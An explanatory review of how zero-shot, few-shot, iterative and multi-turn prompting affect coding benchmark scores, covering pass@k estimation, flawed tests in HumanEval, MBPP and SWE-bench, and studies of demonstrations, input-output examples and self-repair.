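# How Zero-Shot, Few-Shot, Iterative and Multi-Turn Prompting Change Measured Coding Ability

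## How a coding score is produced, and what can vary

A large language model is a program that generates text, including computer code. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well these models write code. A benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks with tests that a computer can run. The model generates a program for each written task, and the evaluator runs that program against the task's tests. The score is the share of tasks for which the program passes.

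A coding score describes a model under particular conditions. An evaluator can send one prompt and grade the first answer (zero-shot), show the model worked solutions to other tasks beforehand (few-shot), let it try again after an error (iterative), or reveal the requirement gradually over a conversation (multi-turn). One model can get quite different scores under these practices. The full set of conditions is the prompting regime. The simplest regime is single-pass, in which the model answers one prompt once, without feedback.

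The small task "return the second-largest number in a list" helps tell the regimes apart. For [8, 2, 5], the answer is 5. For [5, 5, 3], both 5 and 3 are defensible, depending on whether equal numbers count separately or as a single value. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the tests check. Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) includes a task to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or dropping repeated numbers altogether. A contest problem in *IntentCoding* (2026) requires the second-largest element, and its writer removed the ambiguity by stating that all the elements are distinct.

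### Four benchmarks

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests per task. Each task gives a function's name and inputs and a short description. The team wrote the tasks by hand because models train on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that contains solutions to existing problems. They graded programs by running them, because programs that look very different can do the same job.

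*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers. Each task has three tests and a description that is usually one sentence long.

BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that together require calls to 139 existing software libraries, for jobs such as computation, plotting and networking. According to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), it has two versions, one with a structured description of the function and one with a plain-language request.

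*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model gets an issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Some tests fail before the change and must pass after it, and others check that nothing else broke. SWE-bench Verified is a later subset of 500 tasks vetted by human reviewers.

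The best models now score near the maximum on most of these benchmarks. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, puts the leading models at 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP and at around 60% on BigCodeBench. In October 2023, the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of issues. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models. The test conditions also changed between those two scores. Claude 2 wrote its change in one attempt from files that a search program had picked out, while Opus 5 could run commands in the project. SWE-bench Verified also uses 500 vetted tasks, a cleaner set than the original.

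### What the tests decide

The tests that determine the score are normally hidden from the model. MBPP is an exception, because its usual prompt includes all three tests. According to *PaT* (2026), this leaks the grading criteria to any method that picks among candidate programs or revises them.

Tests can be too lenient. One MBPP task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model deleted all the occurrences, and none of the task's three tests caught the error. The team then wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. Of the 33 that the model had apparently solved, 29 still passed, which suggests that about 12% of the "solutions" were wrong. Later versions of these benchmarks add many more tests. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 750 per task in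 HumanEval+.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix with any other name fails. The share among all 500 tasks is surely lower, because those 138 were the most likely to be faulty. But OpenAI then audited the suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test expected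 two.

A passing solution isn't necessarily acceptable code either. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged many of them.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators often collect several programs per task. The standard measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the hidden tests.

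Suppose a model writes ten programs for the second-largest task, and the hidden tests expect 3 for [5, 5, 3]. Seven programs sort the list and take the second entry, so they fail. Three drop duplicates first and pass. With n samples, of which c are correct, Chen and colleagues' estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all come from the failures. For k = 1 that chance is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to pick five failures and 252 ways to pick any five programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

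A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.83 here, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased, with results too low on average. The observed rate c/n is sometimes above and sometimes below the true rate, and these errors no longer cancel once 1 − c/n is raised to the power k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per task.

Pass@k credits the model with the best of its k programs, as judged by the hidden tests. A version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% when credited with the best of 100. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Austin and colleagues' headline result for MBPP, 59.6%, is likewise the share of problems for which at least one of 80 programs passed. Only about one in six of the individual programs passed.

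The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A model that solves every task 30% of the time and a model that always solves the same 30% of tasks both have a pass@1 of 0.30. With five tries, the first scores about 0.83 and the second still scores 0.30. Strong recent models look more like the second. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), a study of code for quantum computers, the strongest models gained at most about 6 points between pass@1 and pass@5, and GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on three of four test suites, while weaker specialised models gained up to 38 points. The strongest models gained little partly because they had little room to improve, since the best pass@1 on the easiest suite was already 98.7%.

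Sampling many programs works well for short functions, because each extra one takes very little compute. Repository tasks take a lot of compute to run, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that the method does not carry over to them. SWE-bench results are usually just the percentage of issues resolved.

### The four choices in a prompting regime

An evaluator chooses how many attempts count, what the prompt contains, what feedback the model gets after a failure, and whether the requirement is given all at once or over several turns.

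A zero-shot prompt contains no worked solutions to other tasks. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, each consisting of another task and its solution. Demonstrations are easy to confuse with input-output examples, which give a sample input to the requested program and the correct output. If the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, a demonstration might show a function that finds the longest word in a sentence. That may affect the score, but it doesn't show how to treat duplicates. The input-output example "[5, 5, 3] gives 3" shows that duplicates count once.

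Papers use "few-shot" for both demonstrations and input-output examples. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) tested 221 tasks in 32 prompt versions. Their "few-shot" versions contain two input-output examples and no demonstrations. They also manually deleted any examples already in the original prompts to get a clean zero-shot baseline. Few evaluators do that with HumanEval, whose descriptions generally include sample calls, so a "zero-shot" HumanEval score usually comes from prompts that contain input-output examples.

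A model may not use an example given in its prompt. The software company MacPaw publishes models' answers to a Swift version of a HumanEval task that asks for the second-smallest number in a list. The prompt shows that the input [1, 1] should return nil, Swift's marker for "no value", which implies that equal numbers count once. Several of the answers still sort the list and return the second entry, so they fail.

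After a failure, the evaluator can return nothing, an error from the compiler (the program that checks and translates code), a test result, or a reviewer's comment. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds nine combinations of these on top of BigCodeBench. Compiler errors don't help with the second-largest task, because both readings are valid code. A test report of "expected 3, got 5" shows which reading is intended, but only if someone wrote a test with a repeated number. A model can also attempt self-repair, revising its failed code based on its own diagnosis. If it learns only that the code failed, it has to guess the reason.

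Finally, the model can receive the requirement all at once or over several turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The model might ask, "Do equal numbers count once?", and the user might say yes. Or the model might return the sorting version, and the user, after trying [5, 5, 3] and getting 5, might reply that duplicates should count once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested a third pattern by splitting complete benchmark tasks into fragments and revealing at most one per turn. Turns differ from steps, which are the actions an agent takes by itself within a turn, such as running a test in a repository.

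### More information or more chances

The input-output example, the failed test, the answer to the clarifying question and the later correction all give the model the same information, that duplicates count once. The example requires the prompt's writer to foresee the problem, the test requires its author to cover the case, the question requires the model to identify the ambiguity, and the correction requires the user to spot the wrong answer. After a failed test or a correction, the model also has to revise code it has already written.

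Extra samples give the model no new information. In the ten-program example pass@5 is 0.92, but all ten programs were written from the same information, and some guessed the reading that the tests happened to enforce. If all ten had guessed wrong, c would be 0 and so would the estimate for every k. Asking the model to check its code again without showing it a test result adds no information either, because the model rereads the same ambiguous sentence. It may catch a slip in the code, but it has no better evidence about what the user meant.

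A gain from feedback may mean that the original request was incomplete, while a gain from sampling suggests that the model can do the task but not reliably. Results on MBPP give a sense of how much an incomplete request can matter. Austin and colleagues rewrote unclear tasks and faulty tests, and on 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their largest model's solve rate rose from 63% to 79%. Clearer wording doesn't explain the whole gain, because they also changed the tests in 30% of those tasks, and some results flipped on tasks they hadn't edited.

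A model may also have learned in training what the prompt leaves out. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly call for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes, so a single-pass score on that task partly measures memory.

### Percentage points and relative change

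Papers often don't clearly distinguish percentage-point changes from relative changes when they compare regimes. A score that falls from 90% to 65% has dropped by 25 percentage points, or by 28% in relative terms (25/90).

Laban and colleagues report one result in several ways. Their introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 points, while the abstract gives "an average drop of 39%" and a figure caption gives 35%. The 39% is a relative drop. For each of six kinds of task, the researchers divided each model's score when given the task in fragments by its score when given the full task, and these ratios average 61%. A small drop in points on a low-scoring kind of task can therefore lower the average a lot. Claude 3 Haiku's score for writing summaries fell only 10 points, from 11.6 to 1.6, but this is a relative loss of 86%.

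Whether a drop is measured in points or as a percentage can change which model looks worse. On the code tasks in that study, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 and Claude 3 Haiku from 44.8 to 31.5. GPT-4.1 lost more points (24 against 13), but Haiku lost a larger share of its score (30% against 25%).

Some papers report the change in failures instead. Austin and colleagues found that hints from a person raised their model's score from 30% to 65% on a set of MBPP tasks. They call this a 50% reduction in error, because failures fell from 70% to 35%, but it is also a gain of 35 points and more than doubles the score. *BenchEvolver* (2026), in which researchers generated harder variants of existing problems, avoids this confusion by giving both scores, 87.0% and 45.7%, and calling the difference an absolute reduction of 41.3 points.

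Percentage-point gains and the share of failures removed differ most near the top of the scale, where HumanEval and MBPP scores now are. A change in prompting that raises a model's score from 95% to 97% adds 2 points but removes 40% of the failures.

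## Examples in the prompt

Examples are among the most common things evaluators add to a prompt before a model's first attempt. Researchers have measured their effect on code since 2021, and the results seem contradictory. Examples raised scores a great deal in some experiments and did nothing in others, and in one 2026 experiment they cut a model's score from 37% to 7%. The results differ partly because some experiments tested demonstrations and others tested input-output examples.

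### Where zero-shot ends and few-shot begins

A prompt is few-shot if it contains demonstrations and zero-shot if it doesn't. A zero-shot prompt can still be long, list the available libraries, tell the model to reason step by step, or give ten sample inputs with their outputs.

HumanEval prompts contain sample calls but are still zero-shot, because the calls are for the function the model has to write. The original MBPP prompt is few-shot because Austin and colleagues placed three solved tasks before the new one. All four tasks came with their tests, so the model saw both demonstrations and input-output examples. An evaluator who drops the solved tasks but keeps the tests gets a zero-shot MBPP score, which isn't comparable with the 2021 results.

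Papers don't always label prompts according to this distinction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, introduced ODEX, a benchmark of 945 tasks drawn from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They call a prompt zero-shot even when the function's description includes a test case, which fits the definition. But Khojah and colleagues call prompts "few-shot" when they contain only input-output examples. They considered using solved tasks but judged them impractical for ordinary users and hard to choose. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, use "input-output demonstrations" to mean solved tasks, where the input is a written requirement and the output is a program. Comparing few-shot results across papers therefore requires reading the prompts.

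Some prompts fit the definition but still make a comparison misleading. In *Prompting Matters*, Yuen, Pangas and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3 write whole Python classes, which are groups of functions that share data. For the zero-shot prompt, they deleted the parameter descriptions, sample inputs and outputs, and implementation hints from the benchmark's text. For the few-shot prompt, they put these back and added one solved class. GPT-4o passed 57.8% of the tests on average with the zero-shot prompt and 82.1% with the few-shot prompt, and the number of fully correct classes rose from 21 to 38 out of 99. The 24-point gain therefore combines the effects of the solved example and the fuller specification.

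The errors suggest that much of the improvement came from the specification. The researchers classified a sample of GPT-4o's failed tests, 536 from the zero-shot prompt and 183 from the few-shot prompt. Wrong attribute names fell from 93 to 0 and missing import statements from 72 to 5, but flawed procedural logic fell only from 77 to 67. A solved class may have led the model to include its imports, but it could hardly have revealed the attribute names that the tests for a different class expect.

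### What an example adds

Input-output examples can clarify formatting details as well as rules such as how to count duplicates. One task in Khojah and colleagues' dataset is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", which doesn't specify the format. The output in the first of its two examples is 01:15:23+01:00, which shows the order of the parts, the separators and how to write a time zone.

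Examples can also contain mistakes. The first example converts 4523 to 01:15:23, which is correct for seconds, but 4,523 nanoseconds is only a few millionths of a second. The second converts 4523605 to the same time of day, which would be correct for milliseconds. A model that followed these examples over the description would convert from the wrong unit.

*Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) investigates which missing facts make models fail. The study ran four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on BigCodeBench and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and kept the tasks that a model failed in all ten attempts. The model then received the test errors and had up to five rounds to fix its code. If it succeeded, it rewrote the original prompt so that a fresh attempt would pass. The rewritten prompt led to at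 least one pass in ten new attempts for 690 of the 2,369 consistent failures, or about 29%.

The researchers then classified the changes in 627 rewritten prompts. The models had added algorithmic detail to 57% of them, a clearer input or output format to 44%, and more sample runs to 24%. These percentages don't measure how much each addition helped. For an MBPP task about converting decimal numbers to binary, the original prompt did not mention negative numbers, and the new one specified a minus sign in front. The models also wrote the new prompts after seeing the tests fail, an advantage a developer writing a first prompt doesn't have. In a survey of 50 practitioners, respondents generally considered examples useful, but only 8% said they put them in more than three quarters of their prompts.

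A demonstration can't settle facts of this kind, but it can show the expected form of an answer, a project's conventions, or how to call a library that was rare in the model's training data. Whether this helps depends on how much of it the model already learned in training.

### Input-output examples in CodePromptEval

Khojah and colleagues tested input-output examples alongside four other common additions to a prompt: the function's signature (the line that gives its name and parameters), a list of available packages, a persona (an instruction to answer as a developer who follows good practice), and an instruction to think step by step. They used the Python half of the CoderEval benchmark, which has 230 functions from 43 open-source projects, and dropped nine functions whose human-written solutions failed their own tests. For each of the remaining 221, they wrote two examples, one typical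 and one covering an edge case.

Each addition could be present or absent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 versions of every prompt and 7,072 prompts in total. Because this dataset, CodePromptEval, contains every combination, the researchers could estimate what each addition does alone and whether two of them reinforce or cancel each other. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B each answered every prompt three times.

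The differences were modest. GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with the step-by-step instruction alone to 57.5% with the signature plus input-output examples. That gap of 10.4 points is about 23 of the 221 tasks. The zero-shot baseline, which had none of the five additions, scored at least 47.1%, so the best combination gained at most 10.4 points over it.

The signature mattered most. Once GPT-4o had it, adding both the examples and the step-by-step instruction gained only another 0.1 points. A regression across all 32 versions showed that signatures and input-output examples raised the pass rate, though the effect of the examples was not statistically significant for Mistral. The examples may have done nothing for Mistral, or their effect may have been too small to detect with 221 tasks. The persona, the package list and the step-by-step instruction had no significant effect on any model.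 Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, passed fewer tests, but the additions affected them in much the same way.

Signatures and input-output examples probably overlap because both show how many arguments the function takes, in what order, and what it returns. The failures of GPT-4o and Llama 3 fit this explanation. Without a signature, their functions often crashed because they expected the wrong arguments or imported things that didn't exist. With a signature, the functions that failed were more likely to run but return a wrong answer.

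Two examples also can't show a model which other functions a project contains or what they do. Of the 221 functions, 144 use other code from the same class, file or project, and none of the 32 prompts included that code. The models solved close to 90% of the functions that need only Python's standard library, but between 31% and 41% of those that depend on the rest of their class.

Small changes in wording also affected the models' errors. When the researchers first wrote that a function "uses" the listed packages, the models made errors by using packages the function didn't need. The researchers reduced this problem by writing instead that the function has access to the packages but does not necessarily use them. Even then, a package local to the project sometimes led a model to import functions that did not exist.

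The examples also reduced code quality. The researchers ran a style checker on the functions that passed their tests to find "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain. Of the functions that GPT-4o wrote from prompts with input-output examples, 71% lacked a docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function. The share was 22% when the prompt combined the persona, the package list and the step-by-step instruction. Adding input-output examples to a prompt with a persona and a step-by-step instruction could increase code smells by more than a third.

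Some of this difference may arise because the prompts are compared on different functions. Examples let a model solve harder tasks, and the solutions to those tasks enter the comparison only for the prompts that produced them. Khojah and colleagues considered the differences too large to be fully explained by this. Their evidence on complexity is weaker. They write that signatures and examples made code more complex, but no combination they measured produced code more complex than the human-written versions.

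### Demonstrations in 360 configurations

Cheng and Mastropaolo tested actual demonstrations, also on CoderEval, which has 230 Python tasks and 230 Java tasks. They ran three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models specialised in code, and GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The number after a model's name is its parameter count in billions, a rough measure of size.

Each model was tested with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only the task. The fixed prompt added three demonstrations, the same three for every task. The retrieved prompt instead added three demonstrations that a search program picked for each task from 100,000 pairs of descriptions and programs in the same language, choosing those whose text was closest in meaning to the task.

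The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. The shortest of their five versions described the job in 21 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each longer version added a rule: follow the signature strictly, handle invalid input, reason privately before writing code, and cover edge cases. They scored the models in three ways: on one attempt at the most predictable setting, on one attempt with some randomness, and on the best of five attempts with randomness. Four models, five system prompts, three conditions, two languages and three ways of scoring make 360 configurations.

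The table gives the percentage of tasks solved under the shortest system prompt, with one attempt at the most predictable setting.

| Model | Java, zero-shot | Java, fixed | Java, retrieved | Python, zero-shot | Python, fixed | Python, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
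| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4 | 7.0 | 17.8 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 20.9 |

In Java, demonstrations lowered every model's score. Fixed demonstrations hurt larger Qwen models more, and the largest fell from 86 solved tasks to 16. In Python, no score moved by more than four tasks. Cheng and Mastropaolo ran significance tests between system prompts, but not between zero-shot and few-shot prompting. The drop from 86 to 16 is very unlikely to be chance, but the Python differences could easily be.

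Longer system prompts recovered part of the loss in Java. With fixed demonstrations, the 32B model rose from 7.0% to 17.0% when the system prompt told it to follow the signature strictly, and to 29.6% when it also told it to handle invalid input. That was still below its best zero-shot score of 42.6%, as was its best score with retrieved demonstrations, 36.1%. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, scoring higher with demonstrations than without. With some randomness in sampling, retrieved demonstrations and the longest system prompt, it solved 44.8% of the Java tasks, five tasks more than its best zero-shot result at that setting (42.6%). With the best of five attempts, the lead was eight tasks.

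It isn't clear why demonstrations did so much harm. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that larger code models already have strong conventions for writing Java, and that unfiltered demonstrations introduce competing ones. The one task whose failures they examined closely came from the zero-shot condition, so their explanation remains a conjecture. The signature rule, a single sentence, more than doubled the score, so some of the failed programs probably followed the form of the demonstrations instead of the interface that the task specified. This would cause more failures in Java than in Python, because the Java compiler rejects a program whose types don't match.

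These results don't contradict CodePromptEval. Both papers tested "few-shot" prompting on the same benchmark, but Khojah and colleagues' examples described the requested function, while Cheng and Mastropaolo's described other functions. The papers' scores aren't directly comparable either, because the models and procedures differ. Mistral Small, the weakest of the three models in CodePromptEval, averaged 46.9% on its Python tasks, while no model in the 2026 study got above 26.5% on a single Python attempt. Khojah and colleagues also removed the nine faulty tasks and corrected wrong function names before running the tests, which lets programs pass that would otherwise fail.

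### Demonstrations against tests

Two research teams tested both demonstrations and test cases in the same experiment. One of them, Wang and colleagues, used three versions of Codex in 2022. With zero-shot prompts, the versions solved 31.9%, 33.6% and 47.2% of the 439 English tasks in ODEX. One to three demonstrations clearly improved the two weaker versions but barely improved the strongest. The team then added test cases to the strongest version's prompt. A single test case raised its score significantly, and adding the rest made little further difference.

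The comparison unfairly favored test cases, because they came from the set used for scoring. ODEX averages fewer than two tests per task, so the one in the prompt was often the only test or one of two, and a program could pass by handling little beyond that case. The contrast with demonstrations still makes sense. The strongest model could already write typical Python solutions to Stack Overflow questions, so demonstrations added little, while a test case gave it information about the particular request.

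Rahman, Shochcho and Fahim (2025), in *AlphaBorno at BLP-2025 Task 2*, found the same contrast with newer models and hidden tests. For a competition to write Python programs from 500 problem descriptions in Bangla, they first had GPT-4o translate the descriptions into English. They then compared a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with solved tasks, and a zero-shot prompt with tests for the requested function. One of these tests was a public test from the competition, and GPT-4o generated the others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

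| Model | Zero-shot | With demonstrations | With tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Grok-3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.6 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.4 | 41.2 | 65.6 |

Demonstrations changed the scores by −5.2 to +2.6 points. Tests in the prompt raised them by 13.8 to 19.2 points, and the weakest model gained the most. In both cases, the model had the examples before its first attempt. Tests that report a failure afterwards are a form of feedback and work differently.

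Some of the 14 to 19 points gained come only from the test in the prompt giving the model the function's name. The hidden tests call a function by name, but the zero-shot prompt that Rahman and colleagues print describes the task without naming it. In one case they report, a model wrote correct logic but named the function `str_to_list`, while the test called `remove_dirty_chars`. Including the function signature in the zero-shot prompt would have separated this effect from the effect of what the tests reveal about behaviour.

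The generated tests could also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues' template for producing them gave GPT-4o the function's signature and the public tests, but no description of the task. One of their printed prompts is for removing the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. One of its generated tests expects an empty string when the function removes "a" from "aaaa", but the correct result is "aa". A function passes this test by deleting every occurrence, the same mistake that Austin and colleagues' best model made on this task in 2021. Such tests raised scores overall, but a wrong one can mislead the model about a request that was clear without it.

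### Unfamiliar libraries

Demonstrations can help more when a model doesn't know the library it must use. In *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied programs that control cars through a standard catalogue of vehicle signals, such as washer fluid level. They wrote 51 tasks covering 17 uses at three levels of difficulty, and senior automotive developers wrote the reference solutions.

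Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), did the tasks under three conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second, which the researchers call zero-shot, had a long system prompt that described the programming platform and listed 745 interfaces. The third, few-shot, added 22 worked examples. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a program resembles the reference solution. Gemini scored 0.28 without a system prompt, 0.34 zero-shot and 0.49 few-shot. The scores for o4-mini were 0.25, 0.30 and 0.49.

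The researchers also gave Gemini parts of the system prompt separately. The list of interfaces alone produced a CodeBLEU score of 0.26, slightly below the score without a system prompt, although three other similarity measures rose a little. The section with the worked examples produced 0.43, and a section with output requirements and a single sample program produced 0.45. Apparently the interface names helped the models little without code that used them, and one good sample helped about as much as 22 examples.

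These numbers show that the models' programs became more similar to the developers' programs, but not how many of them worked, because the score didn't depend on running any tests. A model that copies the layout of the worked examples scores higher whether or not its logic is right. The researchers do describe one task where o4-mini's program ran with the examples, but without them it made incomplete calls to the interface and failed. Correctness plausibly improved along with similarity, since few public programs use the library, but the size of that improvement is unknown.

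### Choosing demonstrations

Demonstrations can help or hurt, so it matters which ones the evaluator picks. Evaluators usually pick examples similar to the new task. AceCoder, an early system, retrieved similar programs as demonstrations for GPT-3.5 and two smaller models. In Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java results, retrieval by similarity was better than a fixed set for the 32B Qwen model and GPT-OSS-20B, but slightly worse for the two smaller Qwen models. Under the shortest system prompt, it was worse than no demonstrations for all four models. Cheng and Mastropaolo used only one retrieval method and note that another might give different results.

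Correctness isn't a sufficient criterion either. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, studied this on sentiment classification, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. They did not test code, but their distinction applies to any demonstration. A demonstration is correct if its answer is the right answer for its task. Its usefulness depends on the rest of the prompt and on the questions that follow, and they define it as

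usefulness of demonstration *i* = error rate without *i* − error rate with *i*

where all the other demonstrations stay the same. A correct demonstration can have a negative value.

In Qiu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the model saw 32 labelled sentences and then had to label a new one as positive or negative. The researchers replaced some of the 32 with edited versions that were still correctly labelled. For example, "I can say … this film is wonderful" became "I can't say … this film is wonderful", and the label changed from positive to negative. When they replaced all 32, accuracy dropped from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the sentences with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" did only mild damage, so disrupting the prompt does not fully explain the drop. They suggest that a model infers more from demonstrations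 than the task itself. After many sentences in which a negation reverses the meaning, it may apply that pattern to ordinary sentences.

The position of the edited sentences also mattered. With 28 of the 32 replaced, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the replacements were in random places and 58.1% when they came last, closest to the question. An evaluator who reorders the same demonstrations could therefore get a different score from a small model.

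Larger and newer models were much less affected, and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected in the sentiment experiment. They also gained less from good demonstrations. On the hard logic puzzles, eight unedited demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-70B from 58.3% to 75.0%, but they raised Qwen3.5-27B only from 82.0% to 87.1%, and Gemma-4-31B fell from 87.3% to 85.9%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with code in 2022, when the strongest Codex model gained least.

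Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java results suggest the opposite about robustness, since their largest Qwen model lost the most. The studies differ too much to settle the question. Qwen2.5-Coder is an older family than Qwen3.5, a program has to match an exact interface while a sentiment label is a single word, and Cheng and Mastropaolo took their demonstrations from sources other than the benchmark. Repeating Qiu and colleagues' experiment on code, with Qwen3.5 or a later family, would show whether the robustness they found extends to programs.

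### Examples as a guide to style

Demonstrations may also change how code looks without changing whether it works. Models tend to write longer code than a task needs, with extra comments and checks. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) tested which kind of prompt keeps code short, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single task, a command-line tool that checks and summarises data files.

He compared four system prompts in 160 sessions, 40 for each. The first was empty, and the second gave instructions, including "Write the minimum code that works." The third contained no rules, only two short Python functions demonstrating a concise style. The fourth combined the instructions with the functions. Nearly all the programs worked under every prompt, so the differences were almost entirely in style.

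In the first turn, all three non-empty prompts made the code shorter, and the combined prompt shortened it most. Bohr then sent the same request for improvements in every session. In this second turn, the code grew substantially with demonstrations alone and moderately with the combined prompt, but stayed compact with instructions. The combined prompt controlled code length best overall. The instructions produced terse code with more defensive checks and less documentation, while the demonstrations preserved more of the documentation and the division into separate functions.

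One possible reason for the difference is that an instruction to write the minimum still applies when the user asks for more features, whereas two short functions illustrate a small program but don't illustrate how to expand it. Bohr's experiment used one model and one task, so it can't show how general the pattern is.

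## Repeated attempts and self-correction

Examples change what a model knows before its first attempt. An evaluator can also leave the prompt alone and let the model try again. Papers call almost any such loop "iteration", but the loops differ in what the model sees on the second try. Four common kinds bring in no judgement from outside the model, such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment:

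- In a fresh sample, the model gets the original prompt again and never sees its first answer.
- In a request to improve, the model sees its code with an instruction such as "make it better", which gives no sign of whether anything is wrong.
- In a review, the model looks for mistakes in its own code, explains what it finds and rewrites the code.
- With self-written tests, the model writes sample inputs with the outputs it expects, and the harness (the software that runs the model's commands) runs the code on them.

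In the fourth kind, only part of the evidence comes from outside the model. Running the code shows what it returns, but the model itself supplies the expected output. If a model takes "second-largest" to count duplicates separately, it will write a test that expects 5 for [5, 5, 3], and its sorting program will pass even if the task intended 3.

Most experiments on retrying use the benchmark's own tests to decide when the model can stop, and several also show the model the errors from those tests. Their self-repair results therefore probably overstate what a model could do unaided.

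### Comparing at equal cost

A second attempt raises the score even if the model learns nothing from the first, because its output varies. A fair test therefore compares self-repair with a fresh, independent attempt rather than with stopping after one try.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The model solves 50 of them with probability 0.6 per attempt and can never solve the other 50. Its pass@1 is 0.30, which leaves 70 failed tasks, 20 of them solvable. A fresh sample solves 60% of those 20, or 12 tasks, which is 17% of the failures and brings the total solved to 42. A repair step that fixes 20% of the failures solves 14 tasks and brings the total to 44.

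An evaluator who compared repair only with the first attempt would report a gain of 14 points, although resampling alone would gain 12. If the model instead solved every task with probability 0.3, repair would do worse than resampling, because a fresh sample would succeed on 30% of the tasks the model failed on its first attempt.

The number of tokens each attempt uses also matters. A repair prompt contains the failed program, and the answer often contains an explanation, so one repair can use as many tokens as two fresh samples. In the first example, two fresh samples after the first attempt would solve about 47 of the 100 tasks, compared with 44 with one repair.

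### Early results on repair

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared self-repair with independent attempts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B. The tasks came from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder set of interview and contest problems, which supplied 300 of them. The model wrote several programs, and the researchers ran them on the task's tests. If none passed, the researchers gave the model each program with its error message, and the model explained the failure and wrote a corrected version. Every program counted towards the budget, so ten initial programs with one repair each were compared with 20 independent attempts (pass@20).

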